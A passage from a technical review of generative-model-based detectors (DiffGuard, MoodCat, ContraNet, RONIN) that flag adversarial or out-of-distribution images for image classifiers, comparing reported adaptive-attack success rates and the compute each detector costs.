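Haze could also make DiffGuard stop the inversion later. Suppose a photograph of a car has pixel values from −1 to 1 and a mean squared value of 0.5, and haze halves its contrast around mid-grey. The mean squared value falls to 0.125. By the earlier formula for the expected pixel difference, the clear photograph reaches a PSNR threshold of 5.89 decibels at $\alpha_t \approx 0.15$, and the hazy one only at $\alpha_t \approx 0.05$. Guidance then starts from a noisier image, where the same classifier gradient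 moves the clean estimate about twice as far, so the hazy photograph would change more than the clear one.

### Attacks that target the detector too

An attacker can try to change the classifier's label without triggering the detector. Researchers call this attack adaptive because the attacker tailors it to the defence.

Frosst and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both attacked their own capsule detectors by adjusting the image to get a wrong label while also reducing the distance between the image and its reconstruction. The table shows Qin and colleagues' results on handwritten digits for attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong label. "Undetected" means the attack produced that label and escaped the detector.

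| Network | Standard attack: label obtained | Standard attack: undetected | Adaptive attack: label obtained | Adaptive attack: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 86% | 0% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
| Convolutional, predicted class only | 95% | 0% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Convolutional, whole layer | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 71.2% |

The detector catches every standard attack in the table but misses a third or more of the adaptive ones. Qin and colleagues emphasise that the adaptive attack changes the label much less often than the standard one. On these digits, that is true for the capsule network, but the adaptive attack fools the two convolutional networks almost as often as the standard attack, or more often. On photographed house numbers, 79.2% of adaptive attacks on the capsule network succeeded undetected.

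Many successful attacks on capsule networks changed the image so much that it resembled the target class. When Frosst and colleagues tried to turn house-number digits into zeros, several of the altered pictures looked like zeros. With pictures of clothing, they found no shoe that their attack had made the capsule network classify as trousers. They argue that an image that looks like a zero to a person is no longer adversarial, so it is reasonable to accept it. They base this argument on a small number of pictures, and Qin and colleagues rarely saw attacks on convolutional networks make images resemble the target class.

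ContraNet, MoodCat's predecessor, uses a separate generator, which might make it harder to attack. In *MixDefense*, Yang and colleagues tried to alter stop signs so that ContraNet's synthesis would resemble the input despite a wrong label. The synthesis still matched the label, even when the attacker could directly control the encoder's output. They concluded that an adaptive attack would be difficult, if not impossible, but they used a simple single-step attack and showed pictures instead of reporting a success rate.

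They also argued that an attacker can't optimise an image against the whole system at once, because the classifier passes only a discrete label to the generator. This protection is weak because an attacker who has already chosen the wrong label can give it to the generator directly and optimise the image against both networks.

ContraNet's developers later tested a stronger version against attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range and set the detector to reject 5% of clean images. One attack failed on 63.7% of images when it targeted every part of the detector, but on only 38.1% when it focused on the trained comparison network. Four earlier detectors stopped none of the attacks at that setting. Pairing ContraNet with a classifier trained on adversarial examples raised the figure to 89.8%.

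ContraNet is therefore much harder to attack than those earlier detectors, but on its own it still let through about 62% of the stronger attacks. Larger changes made the attacked images resemble the target class, as they had with capsule networks. Changes of 8/255 are usually hard to see, so this resemblance probably doesn't account for most of the failures.

Physical attacks are more constrained because an attacker can't adjust every pixel that a camera records. In *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020) simulated a conspicuous patch covering 40% of the image, optimised over many positions and rotations so that it would work wherever it appeared. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary capsule network, the patch fooled the classifier on 56.5% of images, and the detector caught about half of these successful attacks. When they also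 optimised the patch against the detector, it fooled the classifier about equally often, but the detector caught only one in six of the successful attacks. The detector does keep some of its effect, as Deng and colleagues conclude, but not much on CIFAR-10.

Gao and colleagues report no adaptive attack on DiffGuard, and neither MoodCat's appendix nor RONIN's supplement contains one. MoodCat's random mask would make an attack less predictable, but an attacker could optimise over many masks, as Deng and colleagues did over many patch positions. An attack on DiffGuard might have to follow gradients through dozens of denoising steps, which would slow the attack but not necessarily prevent it.

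Combining DiffGuard with a simpler score makes the detector easier to attack, because DiffGuard never runs if the attacker's image gets a clearly in-distribution score from the simpler method. Hein and colleagues' high-confidence noise images show how easily this can happen when the simpler score is softmax confidence.

### What the detectors cost to run

An energy score requires almost no computation beyond classification, because the classifier has already computed the logits. MoodCat adds three networks in its basic version and two perceptual distances in its full version. Yang and colleagues count the multiply-add operations for each image.

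| Network | Billion multiply-adds | Million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MoodCat's encoder | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| MoodCat's decoder | 0.297 | 3.8 |
| MoodCat's trained scorer | 0.105 | 0.3 |
| Basic MoodCat | 0.408 | 4.6 |
| Full MoodCat, with LPIPS and DISTS | 1.718 | 34.0 |
| ResNet18 classifier | 0.556 | 11.2 |
| WideResNet-28 classifier | 5.248 | 36.5 |

Adding the basic version to a ResNet18 increases the computation by 73%, and adding the full version roughly quadruples it. Yang and colleagues say the full version takes slightly more computation than a ResNet18, but by their figures it needs three times as many operations. Most of those operations are for comparing the images rather than generating them.

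The basic version is less accurate than the full version. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its average AUROC over six OOD datasets is 88.80%, compared with 91.39%, and its FPR@95 is 43.52%, compared with 38.83%. It uses less than a quarter of the computation, so it may still be a reasonable choice for a small device.

DiffGuard takes far more computation because it runs a large network many times for each image. On one V100, an older data-centre graphics processor, Gao and colleagues measured 0.05 images per second for the GDM version and 0.53 for the LDM version, or about 20 and 1.9 seconds per image. Checking 10,000 images would take the GDM version more than two days and the LDM version a little over five hours. The main reason to use the slower GDM version is that it detects better on ImageNet.

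RONIN's running time depends on its generator. Nguyen and colleagues report the average time per image, with Pascal VOC as the in-distribution dataset. The last two columns show FPR@95 for the two OOD datasets.

| Generator | Steps | Seconds per image | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstaFlow | 1 | 0.03 | 31.34% | 25.74% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 5 | 0.19 | 27.94% | 20.00% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 20 | 0.83 | 25.84% | 18.91% |
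| Stable Diffusion 3 | 20 | 2.86 | 21.09% | 18.89% |

Reducing Stable Diffusion 2 from 20 steps to five makes it more than four times as fast, but RONIN then accepts 2.1 percentage points more OOD objects on MS-COCO and 1.1 more on OpenImages. InstaFlow is six times faster than the five-step version but less accurate. At an average of 0.03 seconds per image, it could process about 33 images per second, roughly the rate of ordinary video. Images with more predicted classes take longer because RONIN repaints once for each class.

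### Ways to save computation

Reducing the number of steps works well for RONIN and for DiffGuard's LDM version, but it would usually cost the GDM version accuracy.

Another option is to shrink the image. In ContraNet, the classifier received images of 224 × 224 pixels, while the detector received 32 × 32 copies. The detector needed only about 4% of the operations required at 256 × 256, and it still caught most standard attacks. Those attacks changed the label to something visibly wrong, so the mismatch was clear even in a small image. Shrinking would be riskier for near-OOD images, which may differ from the predicted class only in the shape of an ear or a pattern in the fur.

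The operator can also run the generator only when a simpler score is inconclusive, as in the combined version of DiffGuard. If that happens for 10% of inputs, the LDM version's average time falls from 1.9 seconds to about 0.19 seconds per input. Each inconclusive input still takes 1.9 seconds, which could be too slow for a vehicle. The share of these inputs can also rise suddenly. If fog makes the score inconclusive for every camera frame, the generator has to run on ten times as many images when the operator most needs quick answers.

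Using the generator only during training reduces the computation needed for detection even further. SONA and GOOD, two methods from 2025, use diffusion models to create artificial outliers, which help train a classifier to recognise OOD images. SONA changes what ID images depict while keeping much of their background and style, so its outliers resemble near-OOD images. GOOD uses an existing classifier to steer the diffusion model towards images that are unlike the ID data.

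A classifier trained on generated outliers needs no generator after training. If creating each outlier took as long as one check by DiffGuard's LDM version, creating 100,000 outliers would take about 52 hours on one V100. DiffGuard would take the same time to check 100,000 inputs, and each further input would add to that.

Redrawing methods such as MoodCat, DiffGuard and RONIN can protect an existing classifier without changing it, whereas training on artificial outliers produces a new classifier whose accuracy the operator has to test again. Its OOD detection also depends on how well the outliers cover the images it will later receive. Any outliers that accidentally show a known class could teach the classifier to reject ID images.
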